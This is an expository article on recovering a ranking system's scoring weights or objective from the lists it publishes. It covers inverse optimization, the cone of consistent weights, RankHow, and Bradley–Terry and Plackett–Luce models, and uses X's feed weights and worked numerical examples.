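# Recovering a ranking system's objective from the rankings it produces

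## Rankings, scoring functions and objectives

A ranking system, or ranker, takes a set of items and returns them in order. Search engines rank web pages, social media platforms rank posts, and rating agencies rank cars, universities and borrowers. Most rankers sort by a score, and most operators keep the scoring rule private, so outsiders see little besides the lists. The problem of inferring what a ranker maximizes from its lists has come up separately in several fields. It is called inverse optimization in operations research, revealed preference in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. A difficulty common to all of them is that rankers that reward quite different things can return identical lists, and more lists of the same kind may never distinguish them.

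### From scores to lists

A ranker needs something to go on, and each measured property of an item is a feature. Consider a rater of news articles that measures two features on a scale from 0 to 10: how accurate the article is, and how prominent its outlet is. Article A has the features (9, 8), meaning 9 for accuracy and 8 for prominence. Article B has (6, 6) and article C has (3, 2). The scoring function is the rule that gives each item the number by which the ranker sorts, and this rater uses a weighted average:

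score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × prominence

The weight w ranges from 0 to 1. The score depends only on accuracy when w = 1 and only on prominence when w = 0. At w = 0.5, article A scores 8.5, B scores 6 and C scores 2.5, so the rater ranks them A, B, C.

Real rankings often have this form. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) describes it for any number of features. Each item's score is a weighted sum of its features, with no negative weights. Items are sorted from the highest score down, and a fixed item number breaks ties. Chen and Jagadish give university rankings and the assessment of job candidates as typical uses. They note that the weights come from somebody's judgement of what matters, not from the data.

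The list keeps only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten, or squaring them all (they are positive), would produce the same list, so the size of a score has no direct meaning for anyone reading it. Arvind Narayanan made a related point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Twitter's formula at the time multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but this did not give the posts two to four times as many readers. The gain depended on the user and the post, and only the company's own experiments could have measured it.

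Sorting by score also maximizes an objective, the sum of each article's score times the attention readers give its place in the list. Suppose the first place gets a full unit of attention, the second half a unit and the third a quarter. With w = 0.5, the order A, B, C has a total of 12.125 and the order B, A, C only 10.875. The gap of 1.25 is the difference in attention between the two places (0.5) times the difference in score between the two articles (2.5). Swapping any pair in the wrong order raises the total by a product of this kind, so the sorted list has the highest total for any attention figures that fall from top to bottom.

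Going from an objective to a list is the forward problem. The inverse problem is to find which objectives would make a given list the best one available. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys methods for such problems in fields from transport to medicine. An investigator first writes down a forward model with unknown parameters, then looks for the parameter values that make the observed decisions optimal, exactly or approximately. For the article rater, the unknown parameter is w.

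### Four meanings of "objective"

The "objective" of a ranker can mean at least four things: the scoring function, the quantity that the displayed list maximizes, the training loss or the operator's purpose. The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, has all four, and outsiders can see more of it than of most feeds because the company has released parts of its code several times since March 2023.

For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The feed's scoring function multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 system, in which a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The reply weight fell to 5.0 in the weights that X published in August 2026.

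The training loss is the error in the predicting model's forecasts, which training reduces as the model learns from records of what users did. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Changing the weights does not alter a given set of forecasts or their error, but it can reverse the ranking, as an example with two invented posts shows. The weights for likes and reposts stay at their 2023 values throughout the example.

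| | Agreeable post | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like, a repost, a reply | 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.305 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.170 | 0.135 |

Users do not see the raw order of these sums either. The README that X (2026) published with its code lists further steps. One lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the feed, another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and filters remove posts both before and after the selection. The author step makes a post's rank depend on what else is in the list, which no score computed for each post separately can capture. If this step cut the quarrelsome post's score by a quarter because another post by the same author ranked higher, the score would fall from 0.305 to 0.229 and the agreeable post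 would outrank it, even though the weights had not changed. The displayed list maximizes something like predicted engagement with a penalty for repetition, under a set of exclusions.

Ranked lists give an outsider evidence about the quantity that the ranker's behaviour maximizes, but only indirect evidence about the loss or the purpose. "Objective" without qualification therefore means that quantity. The article rater only sorts by score, so finding its scoring function also identifies its objective.

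The operator's purpose is what the people in charge want the ranker to achieve. In January 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, said the goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*. He complained that negative content was increasing the time people spent on the site but not the time they didn't regret. Regret is not among the predicted reactions listed in X's README; the closest are blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights. Musk was still calling for "a complete overhaul of the algorithm" in June 2026, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

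Studies of users suggest a similar gap, though they measure preferences and values rather than regret. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking did not serve users' stated preferences, particularly on political posts, although the company's internal tests had shown that it kept people on the site longer. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes later research that reports a negative correlation between users' explicit values and the values in the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify.

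The weights in a scoring function may not directly reveal its purpose. On the 2023 figures, Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like. Li and Gao presume this is because effortful reactions carry more information about a post's quality. According to Twitter's own documentation, quoted by the website *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the engineers first chose the weights so that each kind of reaction would contribute about equally to the average score, which gave rare reactions large weights. They later adjusted the weights to "optimize for platform metrics". The large weight on replies may therefore be largely due to how seldom people reply.

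### Working backwards from three articles

Suppose an outsider knows the features of the three articles and the form of the rater's rule, sees the list A, B, C, and wants to find w. Article A scores 9w + 8(1 − w), which is 8 + w. Article B scores 6 for any w, and C scores 2 + w. Since w lies between 0 and 1, A scores between 8 and 9 and C between 2 and 3. Every w therefore gives the order A, B, C, so a rater that scores only accuracy (w = 1) publishes the same list as one that scores only prominence (w = 0).

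The consistent set contains every objective of an assumed kind that fits the observations. Here it is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the outsider has learned nothing about w from the list. Other data can narrow the set. Chen and Jagadish describe a hiring committee that weighs aptitude against experience for three candidates, whose marks are (97, 95), (99, 89) and (84, 94). If the two weights add up to 1 and the committee ranks the candidates in that order, its weight on aptitude must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 the second candidate overtakes the first, and below 0.25 the third overtakes the second. Chen and Jagadish call such a set of weights a ranking region, an idea that already appears in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018). Chan and colleagues use the term "inverse-feasible set" for the general case.

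Whether the weights can change the order depends on the items being ranked. One of the committee's top two candidates is ahead on aptitude and the other on experience, so their order depends on the weights. Article A is ahead of B on both features, and B is ahead of C on both, so any positive weights rank the three articles in the same order.

The size of the set also depends on the kind of objective the investigator allows. Multiplying accuracy by prominence gives scores of 72, 36 and 6, and scoring each article by the worse of its two features gives 8, 6 and 2. Both produce the order A, B, C, as does ranking the articles alphabetically. An investigator who assumes a weighted average excludes all of these in advance, and if that assumption is false (a misspecification), the investigator cannot detect the error from this list.

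Two objectives are observationally equivalent relative to a set of observations when they predict the same behaviour on all of them. The weights w = 0 and w = 1 are equivalent on articles A, B and C. They would stay equivalent after a thousand more articles if the more accurate of any two always came from the more prominent outlet. For a news rater, that could be close to the normal case if well-known outlets can afford better fact-checking. The items and queries that a ranker receives in normal use are its ordinary inputs, and they may not include the cases an investigator needs to tell objectives apart, where different features favour different items.

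An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other objective, except those that always lead to the same behaviour. A score and the same score times ten, for example, produce the same list on every input, so they don't need to be told apart. The raters with w = 0 and w = 1 do have different objectives, because although they agree on A, B and C, they would disagree elsewhere, for instance over an accurate report from an obscure outlet and a sloppy one from a famous outlet. The article rater's w is identifiable from articles that trade accuracy against prominence at every possible rate, but not from articles on which the two features always agree about the order. A probe is an input that an investigator chooses because rival objectives predict different answers to it.

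### Predicting a ranker and knowing its objective

An outsider may want only a procedure that returns the same lists as the ranker, which is easier than recovering its objective. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) presents RankHow, a system that looks for simple scoring functions behind given rankings. The paper notes that a perfect function is trivial to construct, since the data table can serve as its own scoring function, but such a table is useless for any item it does not contain. RankHow therefore searches for the most accurate simple function, which can also score new items. A simple function that fits need not be the rule that produced the ranking. For a panel's votes on basketball players, RankHow recovered the top three exactly with a formula that puts 84 percent of the weight on a single statistic. Agreement on three players is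 weak evidence that the panellists weighed performance that way.

A copy of a ranker can predict how it will rank new items and still have the wrong objective. Suppose the article rater scores only prominence, but an outsider has copied it as a rater of accuracy. The copy will be right on ordinary articles, old or new, where the two features agree. But the editor of article B, believing that accuracy counts, might then pay for a revision that raises B's accuracy from 6 to 10. If w is the weight on accuracy, B now scores 6 + 4w and A scores 8 + w, so B ranks first only if w is above two thirds. Because w is 0, the revision doesn't change B's score, and B stays below A. A copy is enough to forecast the next ordinary list, but anyone who wants to change the items or judge what the ranker rewards needs the objective.

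Explaining a particular ranking is another separate task. A leads B by 3w + 2(1 − w) points, where the first term comes from accuracy and the second from prominence. Accuracy accounts for the whole lead at w = 1 and prominence does at w = 0, so explaining why A ranked above B requires knowing the objective as well as the list. On a real platform, it also requires the data. Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter's models learn how to rank from users' past behaviour, and that the company could not release those models or their training data without violating privacy. Outsiders who had the code therefore still could not work out why a given user had seen a given post.

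### Who tries to recover objectives

Rated firms have the most direct interest in recovering a ranking system's objective. A manufacturer that knew an agency's formula could tell which improvement would raise its product's rating the most for the money spent, and researchers have reverse-engineered one agency's product ratings with this use in mind. Website owners who want to rank higher in search results have a similar interest.

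Regulators want to know what large platforms reward. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. It also lets regulators demand an explanation of the design and logic of the largest platforms' systems, and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much a code release would reveal about this. They traced the feed backwards from the timeline users see through the 2025 version of X's repository, which has about 615,000 lines, and found 13 points where the live code depended on something missing from the release. The missing pieces include the production values of 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 in the published files, so an auditor can see which reactions the system predicts but not which of them it rewards.

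Academic researchers mostly audit algorithms without seeing their code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a systematic review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. Researchers usually rely on dummy accounts, scraped pages and observational data, and Bekavac and Mayer hold that such methods can show that a system behaves in a particular way but not why. This is correct for articles A, B and C but too strong for the hiring committee. If the committee does use a weighted sum of the two marks, its published order rules out half of the possible weights.

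## Inverse optimization: the scoring functions that reproduce a ranking

Each candidate's place above the next in the hiring committee's list limits the ratio between the two weights, and together these limits rule out half of the possible weights. Any ranker that sorts by a weighted sum of features produces limits of this kind, so finding its scoring function means finding the weights that satisfy all of them.

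### The cone of consistent weights

Write x_i for the features of item i and w for the weights. The score w·x_i is each feature times its weight, added up. If the ranker places item i above item j, then i scores at least as much as j:

w·(x_i − x_j) ≥ 0

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but only the n − 1 pairs of neighbours need constraints. If the first item scores at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, then the first scores at least as much as the third. A list of 100 items therefore needs 99 constraints, which imply the other 4,851.

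The committee's three candidates had marks of (97, 95), (99, 89) and (84, 94) for aptitude and experience. The first candidate's marks minus the second's are (−2, 6), so the weight on experience must be at least a third of the weight on aptitude. The second's minus the third's are (15, −5), so the weight on aptitude must be at least a third of the weight on experience. When the weights add up to 1, the weight on aptitude must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.75. On a chart with the two weights as axes, the weights that meet both conditions fill a wedge with its point at the origin.

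With more features, the shape is of the same kind. It is a convex cone, because multiplying consistent weights by a positive number or adding two consistent sets of weights together gives consistent weights. On each of the cone's flat sides, two items next to each other in the ranking have the same score.

The weights w = 0 satisfy every constraint, since they give every item a score of zero and leave the whole list tied. They fit any list equally well, so an algorithm that only looks for a fit may return them. In a paper on goodness of fit, Chan and colleagues exclude them by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. This also fixes the scale by picking one set of weights from all those that differ only by a common factor. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, state the requirement more generally, allowing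 at most one set of weights from each ray that starts at zero.

When no weight can be negative, it is enough to require that the weights add up to 1, as the article rater's do. This requirement doesn't work for a feed like X's, which has negative weights for blocks and reports. For example, weights of 1 on likes and −1 on blocks add up to zero, so rescaling them can't make them add up to 1.

Normalized weights still depend on the features' units, so they are not shares of importance. If the article rater measured accuracy from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, a tenth of the weight would produce the same ranking. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* assumes features with a common range and variance so that their weights can be compared fairly.

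### How many orders a weighted sum can produce

Every pair of items has a boundary in weight space where their scores are equal, and their order flips across it. These boundaries cut weight space into cells, and all the weights in a cell produce the same list. The number of cells is therefore the number of different lists the rule can produce.

With two features, the scoring function has one free weight, w. As w rises from 0 to 1, each pair of items changes places at most once, so n items can appear in at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 orders. For 100 items, that is at most 4,951 of the roughly 10^158 possible orders.

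For more features the count comes from a problem about voting. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ*, consider voters who rank n candidates by distance from their own position on d issues. A theorem that Good and Tideman proved in 1977 puts the largest possible number of rankings at

s(n, n) + s(n, n − 1) + … + s(n, n − d)

where s(n, k), an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, counts the permutations of n objects that have exactly k cycles. Weighted sums obey the same limit, with d as the number of free weights, because their boundaries have the same structure. There is one flat boundary for each pair, and wherever the boundaries for items 1 and 2 and for items 2 and 3 cross, the boundary for items 1 and 3 passes through as well.

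*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives a recursion for the same number, Q(n, d):

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1)

A new item adds n − 1 boundaries, one with each earlier item. The existing boundaries cut each new one into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one cell in two. For large n the total is close to n^(2d) / (2^d × d!), so the number of features determines the exponent of n. The last column of the table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders of 100 items, which is the most information, in bits, that such a list can carry about the weights.

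| Features | Free weights | Most orders of 10 items | Most orders of 100 items | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 46 | 4,951 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 916 | 12.1 million | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 10,366 | 19.4 billion | 34 |
| Any order at all | – | 3,628,800 | about 10^158 | 525 |

Real data usually produce fewer rankings than the maximum. CSMetrics ranks computer science departments on measured and predicted citations, with one parameter setting their relative importance. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* reports that as this parameter moves from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders, about 7 percent of the possible 4,951. If each change of order came from one pair swapping places, 93 percent of the pairs would never swap, and their order would give no information about the parameter.

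The remaining pairs can still be quite informative. In the paper's example, the ranking at a parameter value of 0.3 occupies only 0.3 percent of weight space. Cornell, which is 11th in that ranking, could reasonably ask why CSMetrics uses a value at which small changes alter the order. The same instability helps an outsider who knows the formula but not the parameter, since only a narrow range of values produces that ranking.

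The recursion also implies that Q(n, d) equals n! when there are no more items than features. Every order then has a set of weights that reproduces it, provided that negative weights are allowed and the items' features have no special pattern. An exact fit to such a short list is therefore no evidence that the ranker uses a weighted sum.

### When the cone narrows to one direction

A finite list without ties never determines the weights exactly because, as Fatemi and colleagues explain, finitely many strict inequalities that hold at the true weights also hold after any sufficiently small change to those weights. More items can shrink the cone towards a single direction, but only if they include pairs whose trade-offs between features get ever closer to the ranker's own from every side. Genuine ties are more informative because each one gives an equation instead of an inequality. With m features,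 m − 1 independent ties fix the direction of w, although a published tie may only reflect rounding.

Features that take few values prevent this narrowing. Suppose the article rater scores both features in whole numbers from 0 to 10. An article that scores *a* points higher than another on accuracy and *b* points lower on prominence ranks above it when *w* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold has only 63 possible values, and the lowest is 1/11. A rater with *w* = 0.01 and one with *w* = 0.09 therefore rank every collection of articles the same way, even though the second gives accuracy nine times the weight.

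The problem is worse when the features are collinear. If all the items lie on a straight line in feature space, as they would if every extra point of prominence came with exactly one and a half points of accuracy, then every pair has the same boundary. The ranking shows only which side of that boundary the weights lie on, however many items it contains. If both features rise together and no weight is negative, that side is already known, so the ranking adds no information about the weights.

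How much collinear items reveal depends on the kind of objective. Carbonero and colleagues show that when voters rank n candidates by distance, the fewest rankings arise when the candidates are evenly spaced on a line, and even then there are 2n − 2. A voter near the middle prefers the candidates there to those at both ends, a preference that no weighted sum of the candidates' positions can express. The same data can therefore reveal more about a ranker with an ideal point than about one that always rewards more of a feature.

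### Choosing one set of weights

When the cone is not empty, a linear program can find a point in it. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly. For a ranking, the constraints are one inequality for each pair of neighbours and one equation to normalize the weights. The investigator also has to choose which sum to optimize, and that choice affects which point the program finds.

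For the hiring committee, let w be the weight on aptitude. The first candidate leads the second by 6 − 8w points, and the second leads the third by 20w − 5. Choosing w to make the smaller lead as large as possible gives w = 0.39, where the two leads are equal. The middle of the consistent range, 0.25 to 0.75, is 0.5. An investigator who started with a guess of 0.9 and chose the nearest consistent value would get 0.75. All three values fit the list, and it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

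The third method is standard in classical inverse optimization, as described in the review by Chan and colleagues. An observed decision is optimal if it does at least as well as every alternative, but checking the alternatives one by one soon becomes impractical. A ranked list of ten items, treated as one decision, has 3,628,799 alternatives.

Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 how to avoid the enumeration when the forward problem is a linear program. A decision is optimal for such a problem if the objective is a non-negative combination of the constraints that the decision meets exactly. This condition is linear in the unknown objective, so the inverse problem can also be solved as a linear program. For rankings, checking pairs of neighbours also avoids the enumeration, because a list is the best one available if no swap of neighbours improves it.

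Solutions on the edge of the cone also produce ties. At w = 0.75, the fitted rule gives the committee's first two candidates equal scores and no longer predicts which of them comes first. Fatemi and colleagues construct an extreme case, in which an agent picks two numbers between −1 and 1 in one of two situations. Its objective always rewards a high first number, but it rewards a low second number in one situation and a high one in the other. An objective that rewards only the first number omits half of what the agent is choosing, yet it fits even unlimited data, because it scores every second number equally and so makes all of the agent's choices optimal.

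Their remedy is an "incenter" method, which requires each observed choice to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between them. In the example, one solution the method allows has the weights (2, −2, 6), while the true weights are (1, −1, 2). The two sets are not proportional, but both correctly predict the agent's choice in the only two situations that occur, s = 0 and s = 1. The true objective switches from rewarding a low second number to rewarding a high one at s = 1/2, while the fitted one switches at s = 1/3. They would therefore predict different choices at s = 0.4, but that situation never occurs.

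### RankHow and rankings that no weights reproduce

Sometimes the constraints contradict one another, so no weights satisfy them all and the cone is empty. In their goodness-of-fit paper, Chan and colleagues give two common causes, a noisy observation or a model simpler than the process behind the data. An empty cone shows that at least one assumption is false, which the list A, B, C could never do. The investigator must then define what counts as close to satisfying the constraints and look for weights that meet that definition.

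One option is to penalize each pair in the wrong order by the difference in their scores, which keeps the problem linear. The RankHow paper gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the top 100 scores all lie within 0.0001 of one another. Moving the top ten items down 90 places would then add less to the penalty than swapping two neighbours whose scores differ by 0.1. Yet the first error shifts items by a total of 1,800 places, and the second by 2.

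RankHow instead minimizes position error, the total number of places by which items miss their given positions. For each item r near the top of the list and each other item s, it has a variable δ that is 1 if s scores higher than r and 0 if not. The position of r is one more than the number of items above it. Two conditions link each δ to the weights:

if δ = 1, then w·(x_s − x_r) ≥ ε₁

if δ = 0, then w·(x_s − x_r) ≤ ε₂

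Placing k items among n requires k × n yes-or-no variables δ as well as the continuous weights, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. No known algorithm solves all such programs quickly. But fixing every δ leaves a linear program, and the counting argument limits which combinations of δ values can occur. The RankHow paper uses this to prove that, for a fixed number of features, an algorithm can visit every cell in time polynomial in n. In practice, that algorithm was far slower than a commercial solver applied to the whole program.

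The small gap between ε₁ and ε₂ protects against rounding errors. Solvers accept constraints that hold only approximately, so they can report a perfect fit when the scoring function actually produces the wrong order. On ten rows of basketball data, a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ led to position errors as high as 4, while a gap of 10⁻⁴ reproduced the ranking exactly every time.

Tests of RankHow used 22,840 player-seasons from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the publication counts of 628 institutions in 27 areas of computer science. Most of the NBA tests ranked player-seasons by minutes played times an efficiency rating, whose complicated formula includes statistics RankHow did not have. Even so, RankHow's average error stayed below four places per item on both datasets. On one NBA test with five statistics and the top six player-seasons, linear regression had an error of 10.17 and AdaRank,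 a machine-learning method, had an error of 30, both far above RankHow's minimum. A faster variant searches only a small region of weight space at a time. On lists of a million artificial items, it took less than an hour, and its average error was at most 1.5 places per item.

Linear regression does badly because it treats positions as if they were evenly spaced scores. The RankHow paper illustrates this with a five-row table, and the same problem occurs in the following example. Suppose five articles have accuracy and prominence D (10, 4), E (1, 5), F (5, 0), G (1, 3) and H (1, 0), and the ranker publishes them in the order D, E, F, G, H. Any accuracy weight w between 3/7 and 5/9 reproduces this order. Regression assigns the articles 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and finds the weights that best predict those points. Article D's accuracy is far above the others', but its position earns it only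 one point more than E, so regression gives accuracy too little weight. The fitted weights correspond to w = 0.38, which puts G above F.

The vote for the NBA's most valuable player of 2022–23 was a harder test in one respect, since nobody had sorted the players by a formula. Thirteen players received votes. In 1.6 seconds, RankHow found the best weights on eight statistics, with a total position error of 6. Half of that error came from one player, whom the voters placed fifth and the formula placed second. The cell-by-cell algorithm took more than 16 hours and returned an error of 9. Because RankHow's answer is optimal, no weighted sum of those eight statistics, with the required gap between scores, can reproduce the voters' list.

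Their top three are easier to reproduce, and more than one formula does it. With P for points, R for rebounds, A for assists, S for steals and B for blocks, these two both work:

0.02R + 0.14A + 0.84B

0.1P + 0.14R + 0.17A + 0.1S + 0.49B

In the first formula, a block is worth six assists or 42 rebounds, and points count for nothing. In the second, a block is worth about three assists, three and a half rebounds or five points. The set of consistent formulas is convex, so every weighted average of these two also reproduces the top three, including their midpoint, 0.05P + 0.08R + 0.155A + 0.05S + 0.665B. The vote for the first three places is therefore compatible with a continuous range of weights for points.

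### Repeated and imperfect decisions

An outsider who sees many lists from the same ranker can ask how well fitted weights will predict the next one. Fatemi and colleagues answer this for a ranker that never errs, treating each observation as one decision. With d unknown weights and T observations drawn at random from a fixed source, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new case is, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than

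(2/T) × (d + log(1/β))

once T is large enough. For eight weights and 1,000 lists, this is about 2.1 percent at 90 percent confidence. They also prove that no method can improve on the rate d/T in general. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, errors fell at about this rate, and the incenter method did best.

The bound applies to predictions, not to the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. It holds even for articles on which accuracy and prominence always agree, although w then remains unknown. Fatemi and colleagues suggest choosing the next case to shrink the consistent set faster, but leave that to later work.

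Online methods make a prediction before each decision and learn from the result. Their usual performance measure is regret, the total value lost by following the predictions instead of the agent's actual choices, measured by the agent's own objective. Earlier methods with low regret tracked the whole region where the true objective could lie and predicted from its centre. Every decision added constraints to the region, so each prediction took longer than the last. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) compare these methods with their own, which keeps a running estimate instead. Its regret grows only as n ln T, where n is the number of weights and T the number of decisions, and the work per decision stays constant. Unlike the earlier methods, it does not show which other objectives would fit.

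Their analysis also covers agents that make suboptimal choices. If the agent's choices fall short of its own optimum by a total of Δ, the regret bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ n ln T), so four times as much error only doubles that term. This is reassuring for prediction, but regret measures each mistake by how much value it loses, so the learner can keep a wrong weight indefinitely if the resulting mistakes lose little value or never occur.

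Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, argues that errors distort the weights themselves. Standard methods fit weights as if every observed decision were optimal, and when some are not, the result is "compromise weights". For example, if a rater rewarded only accuracy but sometimes ranked good articles from obscure outlets too low by mistake, the fitted weights could include a positive weight on prominence. One response is a noise model, which assigns probabilities to such errors. Kitaoka instead proposes looking for weights whose optimal decision is at least as good as the observed one in every component. In five experiments, this improved the prediction of suboptimal decisions in 14 of 15 comparisons.

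Kitaoka's method is useful for advising a decision-maker but less useful for finding out what the decision-maker wants. Kitaoka proves that, for one broad class of problems, equal weights always achieve a perfect score on the new criterion, whatever the agent did. A perfect score on these problems is therefore not evidence that the agent weighs everything equally.

### Simplicity as a guide to the true rule

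Many scoring functions usually fit a ranking, so investigators often report the simplest. This is reasonable partly because people choose the weights of many published rankings by hand, and a committee is more likely to settle on three round numbers than on eight awkward ones. Simple rules also need less data, because the bound on prediction errors grows with the number of weights. This second argument applies only if the true rule is among those under consideration, and it supports using a simple rule for prediction but doesn't show that the ranker uses one.

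In the basketball example, the simpler formula, which uses three statistics instead of five, is less plausible because it implies that the voters ignored scoring. The number of non-zero weights also depends on how the investigator defines the features. If a data provider sold a "quality index" equal to the average of accuracy and prominence, the rule of a rater with w = 0.5 could be written with one feature, the index, or with two, accuracy and prominence, and would produce the same lists either way. Simplicity may also fail to single out one formula. For articles A, B and C, the two simplest weighted averages are accuracy alone and prominence alone, which are the two that the outsider wants to tell apart.

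Tests on artificial data are more direct because the true rule is known. RankHow's developers ranked items by the sum of their features raised to a power between 2 and 5, then searched for weighted sums of the features themselves that would reproduce the rankings. These sums misplaced items by at most 1.1 places on average. When the features were correlated and the developers added their squares to the sums, the search fit every ranking perfectly, including those produced with fifth powers. An investigator who had only the lists would have seen no sign that the formula was wrong.

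## Fitting statistical ranking models

RankHow and similar methods look for weights that reproduce a list with as few misplaced items as possible. A statistical ranking model allows for misplacements through a noise model, which specifies how often and in what pattern the ranker errs, and so gives every possible list a probability. The investigator chooses the weights that make the observed lists most probable, which works even when the lists contradict one another. Under strong assumptions, the investigator can also use the errors to learn things about the weights that could not be learned from any number of error-free lists.

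### From building a ranker to inferring one

Search engines and online shops fit such models to build their own rankers, which is called learning to rank. An engineer collects examples of good rankings, often from human judges or users' clicks, and trains a scoring function to rank new items similarly. An outsider can run the same software on another ranker's published lists and interpret the fitted weights as that ranker's objective. This interpretation is a claim about how that ranker works, whereas the engineer only needs weights that produce good rankings.

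Bifet, Castillo and colleagues (2005) took this approach to Google's results in *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking*. They recast learning the hidden scores as binary classification and applied both linear and non-linear methods. Usually in this step, each training example is a pair of pages, where the input is the difference between their features and the label records which page ranked higher. The order of neighbouring pages in a list determines the order of all the other pairs, so a margin of error that treats the examples as independent will be much too small.

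### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a ranker places one item above another. If items i and j have scores s_i and s_j, then

P(i above j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of ranking above the other. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent.

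The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole lists. The ranker draws an item for first place, with probabilities proportional to e^score, then draws the second from the items that remain, and so on. For three items,

P(A, B, C) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of about 0.49. The next most likely order, B, A, C, has a probability of 0.22, and the reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 0.02.

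Adding a constant to every score changes none of these figures, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Rankings therefore cannot reveal anything that raises all the scores in a list equally. If a news rater gave every political story a bonus but only ranked political stories against each other, no amount of data would reveal the bonus. Multiplying the scores by ten would not change a sorted list, but it does change the probabilities here. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the order A, B, C has a probability above 99.9 percent.

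To estimate weights, the investigator replaces each score with a weighted sum of features, w·x_i, and finds the weights that maximize the joint probability of the observed orders. No formula gives these weights directly, so software improves a guess step by step. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, presents a general technique for fitting the Bradley–Terry model and its extensions. Each step of an MM algorithm replaces the probability function with a simpler one that lies below it and touches it at the current guess, so maximizing the simpler function can never make the fit worse.

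### What errors reveal

The article rater's list A, B, C gave no information about w, the rater's weight on accuracy, because A leads B and B leads C at every w. But the size of each lead depends on w, and if the rater makes Bradley–Terry errors, the size of a lead determines how often the two articles swap places.

| Pair | Lead if only prominence counts (w = 0) | Lead if only accuracy counts (w = 1) | Chance of the usual order, w = 0 | Chance of the usual order, w = 1 |
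|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 2 | 3 | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| B above C | 4 | 3 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| A above C | 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In 1,000 independent comparisons of A with B, a rater judging prominence would put B first about 119 times, and one judging accuracy about 47 times. An outsider could tell the two raters apart by counting these reversals, although the same articles would not distinguish them if the raters made no errors.

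An error-free ranking shows only which of two articles has the higher score. When a rater makes errors, their frequency also shows the size of the difference, because the noise model converts each percentage into a number of points. We can therefore distinguish the raters with w = 0.01 and w = 0.09, even though they rank any collection of articles with whole-number points identically when neither errs. If an article has ten more points for accuracy than its rival and one fewer for prominence, the first rater would place it higher 29 percent of the time and the second almost 50 percent.

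### When the weights are identifiable

This inference depends on the noise having the same scale for every pair. Suppose the rater cares only about accuracy, but its noise varies between pairs, contrary to the Bradley–Terry model. When it compares A with B, the noise is one and a half times the standard size, so the lead of 3 has the same effect as a lead of 2. When it compares B with C, the noise is three quarters of the standard size, so the lead of 3 has the effect of a lead of 4. This rater produces exactly the percentages in the table for w = 0, and an investigator who assumed uniform noise would conclude that it rewards only prominence. Such a rater is plausible, because it only has to be less consistent when comparing two good articles than when comparing a mediocre one with a poor one.

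Even when the noise is uniform, its size is unknown. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of score differences to noise, so they stay the same if both the weights and the noise double. Investigators usually either set the noise scale to 1 and let the weights take any size, or make the weights add up to 1 and estimate the noise scale.

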